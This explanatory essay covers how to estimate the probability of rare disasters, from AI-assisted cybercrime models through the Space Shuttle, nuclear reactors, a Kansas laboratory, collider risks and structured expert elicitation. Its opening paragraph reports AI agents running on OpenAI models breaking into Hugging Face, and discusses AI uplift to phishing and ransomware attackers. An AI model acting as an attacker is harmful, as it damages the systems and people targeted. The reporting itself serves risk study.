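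Whole scenarios can also be missing. Experts suggested to Murray and his colleagues that AI agents might become attackers themselves, but all nine models have human attackers. The method paper argues that new kinds of attack would probably be a small part of the total over the next 12 months. Seven months later, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The break-in shows that a list based mainly on past attacks can soon be out of date, but it doesn't refute the paper's argument, since ordinary cybercrime may still have caused far more damage that year.

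### Checking the estimates

The best argument for splitting a hazard into steps is that it shows people where they disagree, as it did for the hydrologist and the consultant. It should also show which measurement would reduce the uncertainty most. But in the cyber models, Murray and colleagues found that all four factors contributed about equally, so no single measurement stood out.

It is also unclear how much the benchmarks reveal about real attacks. They measure technical skill, but the panel disagreed most about how many people would attack and how much damage they would do. The AI models of 2025 had their largest effect in the phishing scenario, where attackers mainly need to deceive people, and neither benchmark tests deception. Murray and his colleagues recognise this gap and want to add more benchmarks, along with experiments and incident reports as they become available.

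A record of real harm to compare with the estimates is the hardest thing to find. Murray and his colleagues argue that a numerical prediction can at least be proved wrong, and that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the damage stays flat, someone should review the model. They plan to publish predictions before experiments on AI uplift. They also hope security companies will notice large changes, such as the sharp rise in attacks per ransomware group that one model predicts once AI can solve all of BountyBench.

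These are good tests, but a failed prediction may be hard to interpret. The cyber models assume that attackers have full access to the AI and that defenders don't improve. If ransomware losses stayed flat, the model might be wrong, or safeguards and better defences might have worked. An experiment avoids this problem for a single step, such as breaking into a test network, but it can't show how many criminals will try.

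SaferAI's team thinks the method could also work for biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control, all of which the EU's Code of Practice covers, but the team has tested it in depth only on cybercrime. For biological weapons, the main evidence is how rare attacks have been. Twenty years without such an attack would make a rate as high as 1 in 7 a year unlikely. But it would hardly help distinguish a rate of 1 in 50 from 1 in 5,000, and for most of those years attackers had no capable AI to help them.

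## How have past numerical estimates of rare disasters held up?

Suppose one engineer puts the yearly probability of a dam failing at 1 in 1,000, another puts it at 1 in 100, and the dam then stands for 50 years. The chance of 50 years without a failure is 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%, if the first engineer is right, and 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, if the second is. The dam's record is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely under the lower estimate as under the higher one. That ratio would reach 20 only after about 330 years without a failure.

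A failure in the first year would have favoured the higher estimate by 10 to 1. Estimates are therefore easiest to check for machines that people have used many times and sometimes lost, such as the Space Shuttle. Nuclear reactors have had a few serious accidents in thousands of years of combined operation. There are no accidents to count for a laboratory that nobody has built yet, or for a particle collider disaster that would destroy the Earth, so people can check only the reasoning behind those estimates.

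### The Space Shuttle

The Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the accident commission's report, Richard Feynman compared NASA estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on a given flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000, a rate at which NASA would expect to lose only one Shuttle if it launched one every day for 300 years.

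The engineers' figure had some supporting evidence. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for designs whose early errors had been fixed, and that special care might bring the figure below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

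Officials also treated each safe flight as evidence that the next would be safe. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a third of the radius of a rubber ring that sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of one radius, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. But the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all, and Feynman thought any erosion was a warning that nobody fully understood the joint.

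NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times before retiring it in 2011 and lost two orbiters, *Challenger* and, in 2003, *Columbia*, or about 1 in every 68 flights. The managers' figure may not have been NASA's only estimate. In the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, NASA's director of Shuttle operations said the estimate before *Challenger* was 1 in 10,000. A study for NASA immediately after the accident put the risk at 1 in 78. The table shows how surprising the final record would be under each estimate if every flight had the same risk.

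| Estimate | Chance of loss per flight | Chance of two or more losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Managers, according to Feynman | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| NASA before *Challenger*, according to its director of Shuttle operations | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 11,000 |
| Engineers, according to Feynman | 1 in 100 | 39% |
| Study after *Challenger* | 1 in 78 | 52% |

The record practically rules out both low estimates, but it does much less to settle a second dispute Feynman described, about the Shuttle's main engines. The manufacturer's engineers put the chance that the engines would cause a mission to fail at 1 in 10,000, while engineers at the NASA centre responsible for them put it at 1 in 300. No engine fault destroyed a Shuttle in 135 flights. The chance of this was 99% if the manufacturer's engineers were right and 64% if the NASA engineers were, so the record favours the manufacturer's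 estimate by only about 1.5 to 1. Even this comparison is rough, because the engines improved over the years.

### Estimating the old risk again

After the last Shuttle flights, NASA used what it had learned to estimate how dangerous the early ones had been. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, applied the agency's latest risk model to the Shuttle as it had been at different dates. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, report the result for the first flight as 1 in 12. A news report reposted by Pearlman (2011) in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* gave 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights. By either figure, the engineers who estimated 1 in 100 had also been too optimistic.

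The reconstruction is also an estimate, made with hindsight. If the risk had been 1 in 12 on every flight, the chance of the 24 safe flights before *Challenger* would have been about 12%. NASA may have been lucky, or the model may give too much weight to the two accidents its builders knew about.

Hamlin also found that the risk hardly fell during the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes, which further weakens the managers' reasoning. The risk fell in steps after the accidents, and by the end of the programme it was almost ten times lower than at the start. But according to Benjamin and colleagues, the total risk rose by about 80% when NASA changed how it applied foam to the fuel tank in order to stop using Freon, and a long run of safe flights would not have revealed that increase.

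Formal studies after *Challenger* estimated the risk better than the managers had, but some were still several times too favourable compared with the reconstruction, as Williams, Ross and Nieberding point out in *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*. They blame much of the gap on adding up the failure rates of parts, when most rocket failures start with people's mistakes. The failure rates of parts don't account for mistakes such as a wrong number in software.

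### Nuclear reactors

The first official estimate of reactor accident risk was little more than a poll of experts. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the US government asked experts in 1957 about an accident in which the cooling, the emergency cooling and the containment building all failed. From their answers, it estimated a probability of around one in a million per reactor per year, and admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

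The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was far more thorough. According to *Nuclear Reactors*, a television discussion of the study on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, sixty scientists worked on it with a budget of three million dollars. They traced how failures of pumps, valves and power supplies could combine, and concluded that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. A core melt is more common than the event in the 1957 poll, because the containment may still hold.

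Critics in Congress objected especially to the study's summary, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978), Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues could not say whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but they concluded that it greatly understated the margins of error. According to the Commission's short history, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), the group praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible". The Commission accepted the findings in January 1979 and told its staff to use such methods with caution.

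Two months later, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident combined a small coolant leak with operator errors, and the 1975 study had drawn attention to both. The Commission had just become wary of a method that had pointed to the right kind of accident.

Some people in the industry thought the study had overestimated the risk. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the true risk could be at most four times higher than the study's average and was probably about 12 times lower. It still agreed with Lewis that the study's margins of error were too narrow, and estimated that they were too narrow by a factor of 13. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper named after the study's official number, compared the study's prediction with the record of commercial and US Navy reactors and found that the prediction could not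 be an underestimate.

By 2014 there was a longer record. Benjamin and colleagues counted three accidents with core melting, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 15,000 reactor-years. At the rate that the study predicted, the expected number was 0.75, and three or more would have had a chance of about 4%. But the observed rate depends on what one counts:

| What the analyst counts | Number | Reactor-years | Rate |
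|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents worldwide | 3 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Melted cores worldwide | 5 | 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| Accidents up to Chernobyl | 2 | 4,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Accidents in the United States | 1 | roughly 4,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Accidents from causes the study covered | 1 | 15,000 | 1 in 15,000 |

Three of Fukushima's reactors melted down after the same tsunami, so an analyst estimating how often a given reactor melts down will count five meltdowns, while one estimating how often such an accident happens anywhere in the world will count three accidents. The total is higher if the analyst includes partial melting in smaller or older reactors, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980.

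The third row gives the highest rate partly because its count stops just after Chernobyl. Ending the count the day before the accident would have given about half that rate. The fourth row is arguably the fairest to the study, which covered only American plants. At the predicted rate, the chance of one accident in 4,000 reactor-years was almost 20%, so the American record alone hardly contradicts the prediction.

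Benjamin and colleagues get the last row by leaving out Three Mile Island, where the control room's instruments misled the operators, and Chernobyl, where operators took actions that no analysis of the time covered. With those two accidents excluded, the study's estimate was about right. This comparison helps show how well the analysts handled the failures they considered. But the study gave its figure as the rate for core melting in general, and people who live near a reactor are also exposed to failures that nobody foresaw.

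Benjamin and colleagues conclude that the total risk in 1975 was 4 to 10 times what the study predicted. That error is far smaller than the Shuttle managers' error. It also supports Lewis's main criticism, because the study's margin of error should have included a rate several times higher.

### A laboratory in Kansas

In 2010 the US Department of Homeland Security estimated the risks of the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility, a new laboratory in Manhattan, Kansas, for dangerous animal diseases. The main worry was foot-and-mouth disease, which spreads very easily among cattle and pigs. The department put the chance that the virus would escape and cause an outbreak at nearly 70% over 50 years, with a cost of $9 billion to $50 billion, according to Government Executive's *Panel* (2010). In 2012 it put the chance of an escape at about 0.11% over the same period.

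A 70% chance over 50 years is about 1 in 42 a year. The department's new estimate was 1 in 46,000 a year, lower by a factor of about 1,100. The older estimate covered only the two most dangerous ways for the virus to escape, while the newer one combined 142 events, including tornadoes and earthquakes.

KMAN's *NBAF assessment* (2012) reported that supporters of the laboratory credited the lower estimate to changes in its design. The National Research Council, the part of the National Academies that reviewed both assessments for Congress, agreed that better plans might explain some of the drop. It thought the plans, then 65% complete, were sound. But its *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012) found that the new calculation did not clearly account for the design changes. The engineers had strengthened the building against tornadoes, for example, but the calculation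 still assumed that any wind above a certain speed would release all the material available for release.

Much of the drop came instead from a lower estimate of the risk from ordinary operations. In 2010 the department had found that the virus was most likely to escape through ordinary work, on contaminated objects or through workers without respiratory protection. By 2012 it considered natural disasters about 20 times more likely to cause an escape than ordinary operations, which therefore made up about 1/21 of the total risk, or roughly 1 in a million a year. The reviewers found little justification for this optimism. In at least one case, the department had assumed that its workers would make errors several times less often than similarly skilled people in similar laboratories.

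The reviewers also objected that the department had treated events as independent when they were not, and that it had multiplied several numbers that were each too low. Three inputs each ten times too low would account for nearly all of the change between the two assessments. The department had nevertheless described its inputs as conservative. It had also assumed improvements in disease surveillance and emergency response that did not yet exist.

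The reviewers thought that the department had, by contrast, overestimated the danger from earthquakes, partly by using a type of ground motion that matters more for tall buildings than for a low laboratory. Correcting only this mistake would have made the total even smaller. The reviewers concluded that the assessment was too flawed to use for judging the laboratory's risks, but they did not give their own probability.

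The 2010 figure was not a reliable benchmark either. In *Evaluation of a Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2010), the National Research Council criticised the first assessment for leaving out the daily cleaning of large animal rooms and the nearby veterinary clinics and football stadium. It thought the true risk might be higher than 70%. One department's estimate for one laboratory therefore changed by a factor of about a thousand within two years, and outside experts could attribute only part of that change to the building.

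Operating experience may never show which estimate is right. The chance of fifty years without an escape is 30% under the 2010 estimate and more than 99.8% under the 2012 estimate, so such a record would favour the lower 2012 estimate by only about 3 to 1.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

The smallest published estimates of disaster risk come from particle physics. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened near New York in 2000, some people worried that it might create strangelets, hypothetical particles that could convert the Earth into a different kind of matter. Physicists answered that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the stars. One influential paper used this record to calculate that the risk was below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

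Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that nobody should adopt such a number directly. A calculation gives the probability of harm only if its reasoning is sound. The full probability is a weighted average, like the one for plant B with its possible design flaw:

P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | flawed) × P(flawed),

where the vertical bar means "given that the argument is".

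In their example, a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. A reader thinks there is 1 chance in 1,000 that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, 1 chance in 1,000 of the catastrophe. The chance that the argument is sound and the catastrophe still happens is then almost exactly 1 in a billion. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in a million. The total is just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw.

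A possible flaw in a risk estimate matters much less when the estimate is larger. Adding one in a million to the reactor study's 1 in 20,000 would increase it by only 2%. Only a much bigger flaw, such as leaving a whole class of operator errors out of the model, would need to worry a reactor analyst.

### Where could the two other numbers come from?

Ord and colleagues offer several ways to estimate how often scientific arguments are flawed. Journals retract about 6 in every 100,000 biomedical papers, but one statistical model suggests the figure would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong. The strangelet paper needed around 30 steps, and if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

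These rates are only a rough guide, because physicists' safety calculations differ from hospital drug charts, and many errors in a safety calculation would not change its conclusion. On the other hand, journals rarely withdraw a paper for relying on an accepted theory that later turned out to be wrong. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. He did not know that radioactivity heats the planet from within, so checking his arithmetic would not have revealed the problem.

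In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, two researchers pointed out a flaw in the strangelet argument. The argument relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, but anyone alive to ask the question would be on a surviving planet even if planets were often destroyed this way. The researchers corrected for this using evidence about when planets formed, and got a risk below 1 in a trillion a year, which gave no reason to think that the collider was dangerous.

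The second number is the chance of harm if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what it should be. One option is to use the probability a person would have given without the argument, which might rest on other evidence or on how often people who worried about a new experiment turned out to be right. Weapons testing gives an example of harm from a flawed model. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but they had overlooked a reaction in one of its ingredients. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

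The result depends heavily on this second number. Suppose the reader thinks that a flawed safety argument would leave only a 1 in a million chance of catastrophe, because most imaginable catastrophes are impossible whether or not anyone has proved it. The second term becomes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000, or 1 in a billion, and the total is about 1 in 500 million. That is 500 times lower than the original answer. No experiment could show which answer is closer to the truth. The formula is correct, but it replaces one number that nobody can test with two that are also hard to test.

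It is still useful for finding out what someone has to believe to call a risk acceptable. Ord and colleagues apply it to the Large Hadron Collider, the much more powerful machine near Geneva, which critics feared might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, and 6.5 billion people were alive at the time, the chance of destroying the Earth would have to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, then the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below about 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume a chance that low without further argument, and wanted specialists from outside physics to examine the question.

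### Does the argument prove too much?

One objection is that extra uncertainty could just as well lower the estimate as raise it. Ord and colleagues answer that this is true in general, but that an estimate of 1 in a billion can hardly go lower, because almost any other probability is higher. Another objection is that every argument might be flawed, so no amount of work could be reassuring. They reply that independent arguments reduce the doubt. The main safety paper on the Geneva collider gave three. Several theories imply that small black holes would evaporate almost at once. If the black holes did not evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would have made similar ones that stopped inside the Earth and other bodies. If they were stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still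 see.

A more serious worry is that the argument would forbid almost everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not somehow destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no known way for a pencil to do so, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause the disaster, so the two possibilities cancel out. Their reply works for the pencil, but it is less clear how it applies when someone has proposed a mechanism that few specialists believe, since a determined critic can propose a mechanism for nearly any new technology.

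*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses an objection to the principle that a large enough possible disaster deserves attention even at a low probability. Philosophers call the problem "Pascal's mugging", after an imaginary stranger who demands money by threatening an enormous and very improbable harm. If tiny probabilities count, the stranger can always make the demand seem worth meeting by making the threat bigger. *Big Bang, Low Bar* suggests looking at the credentials of whoever raises the alarm, and adds that the problem does not arise for AI because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny.

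*Probing the Improbable* also applies its formula to its own argument. If there is a 90% chance that this argument is wrong and the report's 1 in a billion should be taken at face value, the estimate becomes 0.9 × 1 in a billion + 0.1 × 1 in a million, or about 1 in 10 million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

One of the safety paper's authors said at a conference that the probability of a black-hole disaster at the Geneva collider was less than 1 in 10⁴⁰, though physicists have not published a figure, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). No one could justify that much confidence in any chain of reasoning. If there were a one in a trillion chance that the physics was wrong, and a one in a trillion chance of disaster if it was, the risk from that possibility alone would be 1 in 10²⁴, or 10¹⁶ times the conference figure. Both figures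 are small enough to ignore, so the overconfidence does little harm here, but it would matter if a court or an agency reasoned the same way about a more likely hazard.

### Famous cases and ordinary forecasts

People remember the Shuttle estimate because the Shuttle failed. Suppose that analysts correctly give each of 1,000 technologies a 1% chance of a disaster during its lifetime. About ten will have one. A historian who studies only those ten will find that every disaster followed a low estimate, and may conclude that analysts are too optimistic, even though the estimates were correct.

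This objection is weak against the Shuttle evidence. If the managers' figure had been right, the chance of two losses would have been one in a million, so even the worst of 1,000 such programmes would be very unlikely to have had two losses. The objection is stronger for reactors, since a result with a 4% chance isn't very surprising in an industry that people chose to study because of its accidents. The Kansas laboratory attracted attention because its two assessments were so far apart, so we can't use it to judge how much a typical assessment would change if repeated. Cases like these are more useful for learning how estimates go wrong than for measuring how often they do.

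Rockets give a somewhat broader sample. Benjamin and colleagues note that 390 of the world's 4,378 launches between 1957 and 1999 failed, enough to follow whole families of rockets from their first flights. They compared the total risk at the start with the part that came from known causes. The total was about ten times the known part for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which engineers had developed in a great hurry, and about three times for the American Atlas. The two were about equal for Delta, which used proven technology.

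From this they derive a rough allowance for unrecognised causes. For a new technology developed under time pressure, with cost or schedule given at least as much priority as safety, they suggest adding about four times the calculated risk, so a calculated 1 in 1,000 would become 1 in 200. This correction is sensible for rockets, but most of the data come from space programmes, and nobody knows whether a similar factor would apply to a chemical or a laboratory.

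Audits of environmental impact statements reduce the selection problem further, because auditors do not select cases because a disaster happened. Paul Culhane (1987) compared 239 forecasts from 29 American statements with what happened after the projects went ahead. Few forecasts were clearly wrong, often because they were vague, and fewer than a third closely matched the outcomes. For example, a forecast that a project will have "some effect on traffic" is hard to get wrong but of little use to people who live on the road.

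The ecologist Ralf Buckley (1991) looked at Australian predictions that were precise enough to test. He measured accuracy by comparing the size of the actual effect with the predicted one, and found an average of 44%, so the typical error was more than a factor of two. Accuracy averaged 53% where the effect was no worse than predicted but only 33% where it was worse, so the large errors tended to underestimate the harm. His sample was not random, because auditors can check only projects whose effects someone has measured.

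These audits mostly cover everyday effects, such as dust, noise and water quality, so they do not directly test estimates of rare disasters. Ord and colleagues suggest a closer test, in which researchers check a model against smaller accidents of the same kind. If a model of an oil port predicts one total loss of cargo in 2,000 years and 20 small spills in ten, researchers can check the second prediction against the port's records within a decade. Sixty small spills would be good evidence that the model is wrong somewhere, but twenty would only mildly support the 1-in-2,000 figure, because a ship can lose its whole cargo for reasons that never cause a small spill.

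## Can structured questioning of disagreeing experts give calibrated probabilities?

An agency can test its experts by asking them questions in their field to which it already knows the answers, much as it can test a model of a port against the port's spill records. If the experts do badly, the agency has reason to distrust their estimates for a disaster that has never happened.

Many experts are poorly calibrated. Someone who gives ranges with 90% confidence should miss the true value on about one question in ten. Most people miss far more often because their ranges are too narrow, which psychologists call overconfidence. One common explanation is that people start from a best guess and don't widen the range enough. They also find it easier to think of reasons the guess is right than ways it could be wrong, and clients may prefer an adviser who sounds sure.

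Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, found that fewer than a third of the individual experts across 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015 were statistically accurate. Luck could not plausibly explain the mismatch between the other experts' ranges and the true answers. The usual cause is overconfidence, which makes the ranges too narrow, but an expert can also fail by guessing too high every time.

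### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

In 1988, the mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed a way of scoring experts that analysts now call the classical model. Experts answer two kinds of questions. The target questions are the ones the agency needs answered, and nobody knows the answers. The test questions come from the same field, and the analyst knows the answers or will learn them soon, but the experts don't. For example, in a study of whether Asian carp would establish themselves in Lake Erie, researchers gave 11 experts 15 test questions.

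An expert gives three values for each question. For example, she might answer 2, 6 and 15 micrograms per litre when asked how much arsenic a laboratory found in a certain well. This means she thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value is below 2, a 50% chance that it is below 6 and a 95% chance that it is below 15. The three values divide the possible answers into four bins. Over many questions, 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers should fall in the respective bins.

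The calibration score measures how far the actual shares are from these. If there are N questions, sᵢ is the share of answers that fell in bin i, and pᵢ is the share that should have, the analyst calculates

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ),

where the sum is the relative information between the two sets of shares. It is zero if they match exactly and grows as they move apart. If the expert's probabilities are accurate, the whole statistic roughly follows a standard curve, the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The analyst uses this curve to find the p-value, which is the chance that an accurate expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. That p-value is the calibration score, so higher is better.

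Suppose that 2, 3, 3 and 2 of ten answers fall in the four bins. The statistic is

20 × (0.2 ln 4 + 0.3 ln 0.667 + 0.3 ln 0.667 + 0.2 ln 4) ≈ 6.2,

and the p-value is about 0.10. With the same shares in twenty questions, the statistic doubles to about 12.4 and the p-value drops to about 0.006. The expert is no worse than before, but bad luck is now a much less likely excuse.

The first score is lenient. Four of the ten answers fell outside the expert's 90% ranges, and a well-calibrated expert would have about a 1.3% chance of missing four or more. The calibration score is higher than 1.3% because it tests for every kind of mismatch, not just narrow ranges. Ten questions may therefore not reveal quite serious overconfidence. The scores are also unstable. Cooke (2008) noted that removing one of ten test questions often changes a weighted panel's calibration score by a factor of two or three.

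The Brier score is calculated for each forecast separately, while the classical model scores a whole set of answers together. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, use a coin to explain why. A forecaster who gives heads a 50% chance on every toss gets the same Brier score whether 50 of 100 tosses come up heads or all 100 do. Comparing the forecast share of heads with the observed share would reveal the error in the second case, although a rival who had noticed the bias would still get a better Brier score.

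### From scores to weights

An expert could get a good calibration score with ranges so wide that they are useless. The classical model therefore also gives each expert an information score, which is higher when the ranges are narrow compared with the full span of the panel's answers. An expert's weight depends on the product of the two scores. An online course from TU Delft gives an example with three experts:

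| Expert | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.000036 | 1.418 | 0.00005 | 0.007% |
| B | 0.608 | 0.558 | 0.339 | 43% |
| C | 0.327 | 1.354 | 0.443 | 57% |

Expert A gets almost no weight despite having the highest information score. Information scores usually differ by a factor of two or three within a panel, while calibration scores can differ by a factor of thousands, so narrow ranges can't make up for poor calibration. In the 33 studies, the best expert's calibration score was typically about 890,000 times the worst expert's. B is better calibrated than C, but C gets more weight because both are reasonably well calibrated and C's ranges are much narrower.

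Analysts also usually set a minimum calibration score and give no weight to anyone below it. They choose the cut-off that gives the weighted panel the best score on the test questions. With this cut-off, experts can't expect to gain weight in the long run by stating ranges they don't believe.

Hanea and Nane call the method fairly demanding in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. The analyst has to find enough suitable test questions, and the 33 studies used between 7 and 17. An agency could skip this work by giving every expert the same weight, so the scores need to improve the result enough to justify the work.

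### Do the weights work on new questions?

Colson and Cooke found that panels with performance weights scored better than panels with equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies. But they used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the result, which favors performance weights. A fair test needs questions that weren't used to set the weights. Since the answers to the target questions rarely become known, researchers usually set the weights with some of the test questions and judge them on the rest.

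In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen compared performance weights with equal weights by leaving out one question at a time. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favourable would happen by chance about 21% of the time. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng then found a significant advantage for performance weights in a set of 28 studies, but no significant difference in a set of 40.

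Cooke objected that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives heads an 80% chance, another gives it 20%, and a coin then lands heads and tails equally often. The two experts deserve equal weight, so together they give tails a 50% chance. If the analyst leaves out one tail, the first expert looks four times as good as the second, and the panel's weighted chance for that tail drops to 32%. Repeated for each of ten tosses, this makes the panel look about a hundred times worse by the usual measure of fit. The objection is correct, but the bias will often be smaller in real panels, which have more questions in common and less extreme experts.

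Colson and Cooke avoided most of this problem by setting the weights with 80% of the questions, testing them on the other 20%, and averaging over every such split. Performance weights scored better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the methods were equally good, the chance of this would be about 1 in 1,000. The difference varied widely between studies. In one, the performance-weighted panel scored 7.5 times as high as the equally weighted panel, and in another it scored less than half as high.

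The score in this comparison is again calibration multiplied by information. When 80% of the questions were used to set the weights, the weighted panels had about twice the information of the equally weighted ones but only about 75% of the calibration score. They scored higher overall because their ranges were much narrower, though slightly less well calibrated. Colson and Cooke consider the loss small, since individual experts' calibration scores often differ by a factor of 10,000. Giving up some calibration for narrower ranges is probably reasonable when planning a hospital's budget, but an agency that mainly fears underestimating a catastrophe has less reason to do so.

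Unequal weighting also helps more when at least one expert is well calibrated. The weighted panel typically scored 54% higher than the equally weighted panel on new questions when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.05, but only 14% higher when that score was below 0.05.

A newer comparison by Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) looked at single best forecasts instead of ranges. The performance-weighted panel's median improved on a plain average of the experts' own medians by 65%. The equally weighted panel's median improved on it by 46%, so equal weights gave most of the benefit. Cooke took part in much of this research on his own model, but other researchers have also found an advantage. Justin Eggstaff and colleagues tested older studies in 2014, and the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million predictions.

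### Letting experts talk first

An expert may also give a bad answer because he misread the question or did not know about a study. The IDEA protocol, which the ransomware panel followed, deals with this by letting experts talk between two rounds of private estimates. Researchers in Australia developed it largely for environmental questions. The letters stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate:

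1. *Investigate.* The experts read the same background material and answer each question alone.
2. *Discuss.* A facilitator shows everyone the answers, usually without names, and asks the group about the differences. The experts share evidence and settle what the question means, but they don't have to agree.
3. *Estimate.* Each expert answers again in private.
4. *Aggregate.* The analyst combines the second answers, with equal or performance weights.

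In the usual format, experts first give the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess, and finally say how confident they are that the truth is inside the range. Asking for the extremes first should make experts less likely to stay too close to their best guess. The analyst then adjusts the ranges to a common level of confidence. For instance, an expert might estimate the arsenic in a well at 4 to 12 micrograms, with a best guess of 6 and 60% confidence. To get a 90% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60, or 1.5, which gives 3 to 15. This assumes that confidence grows in proportion to width, which is only roughly true.

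The discussion could help the hydrologist and the consultant, who differed mainly about how fast arsenic moves through the ground. If one of them has tracer measurements from the site, the other may change his estimate. But the discussion also makes the second answers less independent. If four people change their minds after hearing a confident fifth, their agreement is little more evidence than the fifth person's opinion alone, so the analyst should keep both the first and second answers.

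### Representing a whole field

In the 1980s, two large studies of earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the eastern United States gave very different results for some of the same sites. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Department of Energy and the power industry's research institute set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to find out why. The committee concluded that much of the disagreement came from how the studies had used their experts. It published its own procedure, also called SSHAC, in 1997, and Ake, Munson and colleagues later updated it for the Commission.

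The procedure is meant to represent the centre and full range of views that informed specialists could defend after seeing all the evidence, rather than to reach a consensus or find the best expert. To do this, it gives people separate roles. A *proponent* argues for a particular model, such as her own theory of how a fault moves. An *evaluator* has to weigh every serious model, including those he dislikes, and give each a probability. A review panel follows the work from the start and can object while there is still time to change it.

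The SSHAC procedure has four levels of effort. At Level 3, a small team does the evaluation, while at Level 4 each member of a larger panel builds a separate model. Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues (2009) reviewed experience with both in *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs*. The procedure is still used for earthquakes and other hazards. According to Bebbington, in *New Frontiers in Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis*, a seven-member team used Level 3 from 2021 to 2024 to study the volcanic hazard at the Idaho National Laboratory, a nuclear research site.

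The SSHAC process normally doesn't score evaluators on test questions. Evaluators who badly underestimate the uncertainty may have to defend their estimates to colleagues and reviewers, but nobody measures how often their past ranges contained the true value.

### A volcano under Yucca Mountain

The plan to bury nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain led to one of the best-documented uses of this approach. Small extinct volcanoes lie near the site, and some specialists worried that magma might rise through a crack into the waste. In 1996 ten experts estimated how often this would happen, and *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* gives their results.

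Each expert built a logic tree, a diagram that branches wherever the expert was unsure, and gave every branch a probability. The tree might branch on whether to count eruptions over the past one million or five million years, on how many old volcanoes lie buried, and on how long the cracks could be. A computer then calculated the yearly frequency for each path through the tree, which produced a full distribution for each expert.

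| Source | Average estimate, per year | 90% range, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest expert (Wendell Duffield) | 1 in 625 million | 1 in 11 billion to 1 in 230 million |
| Highest expert (George Thompson) | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 140 million to 1 in 14 million |
| All ten, equally weighted | 1 in 67 million | 1 in 1.9 billion to 1 in 20 million |

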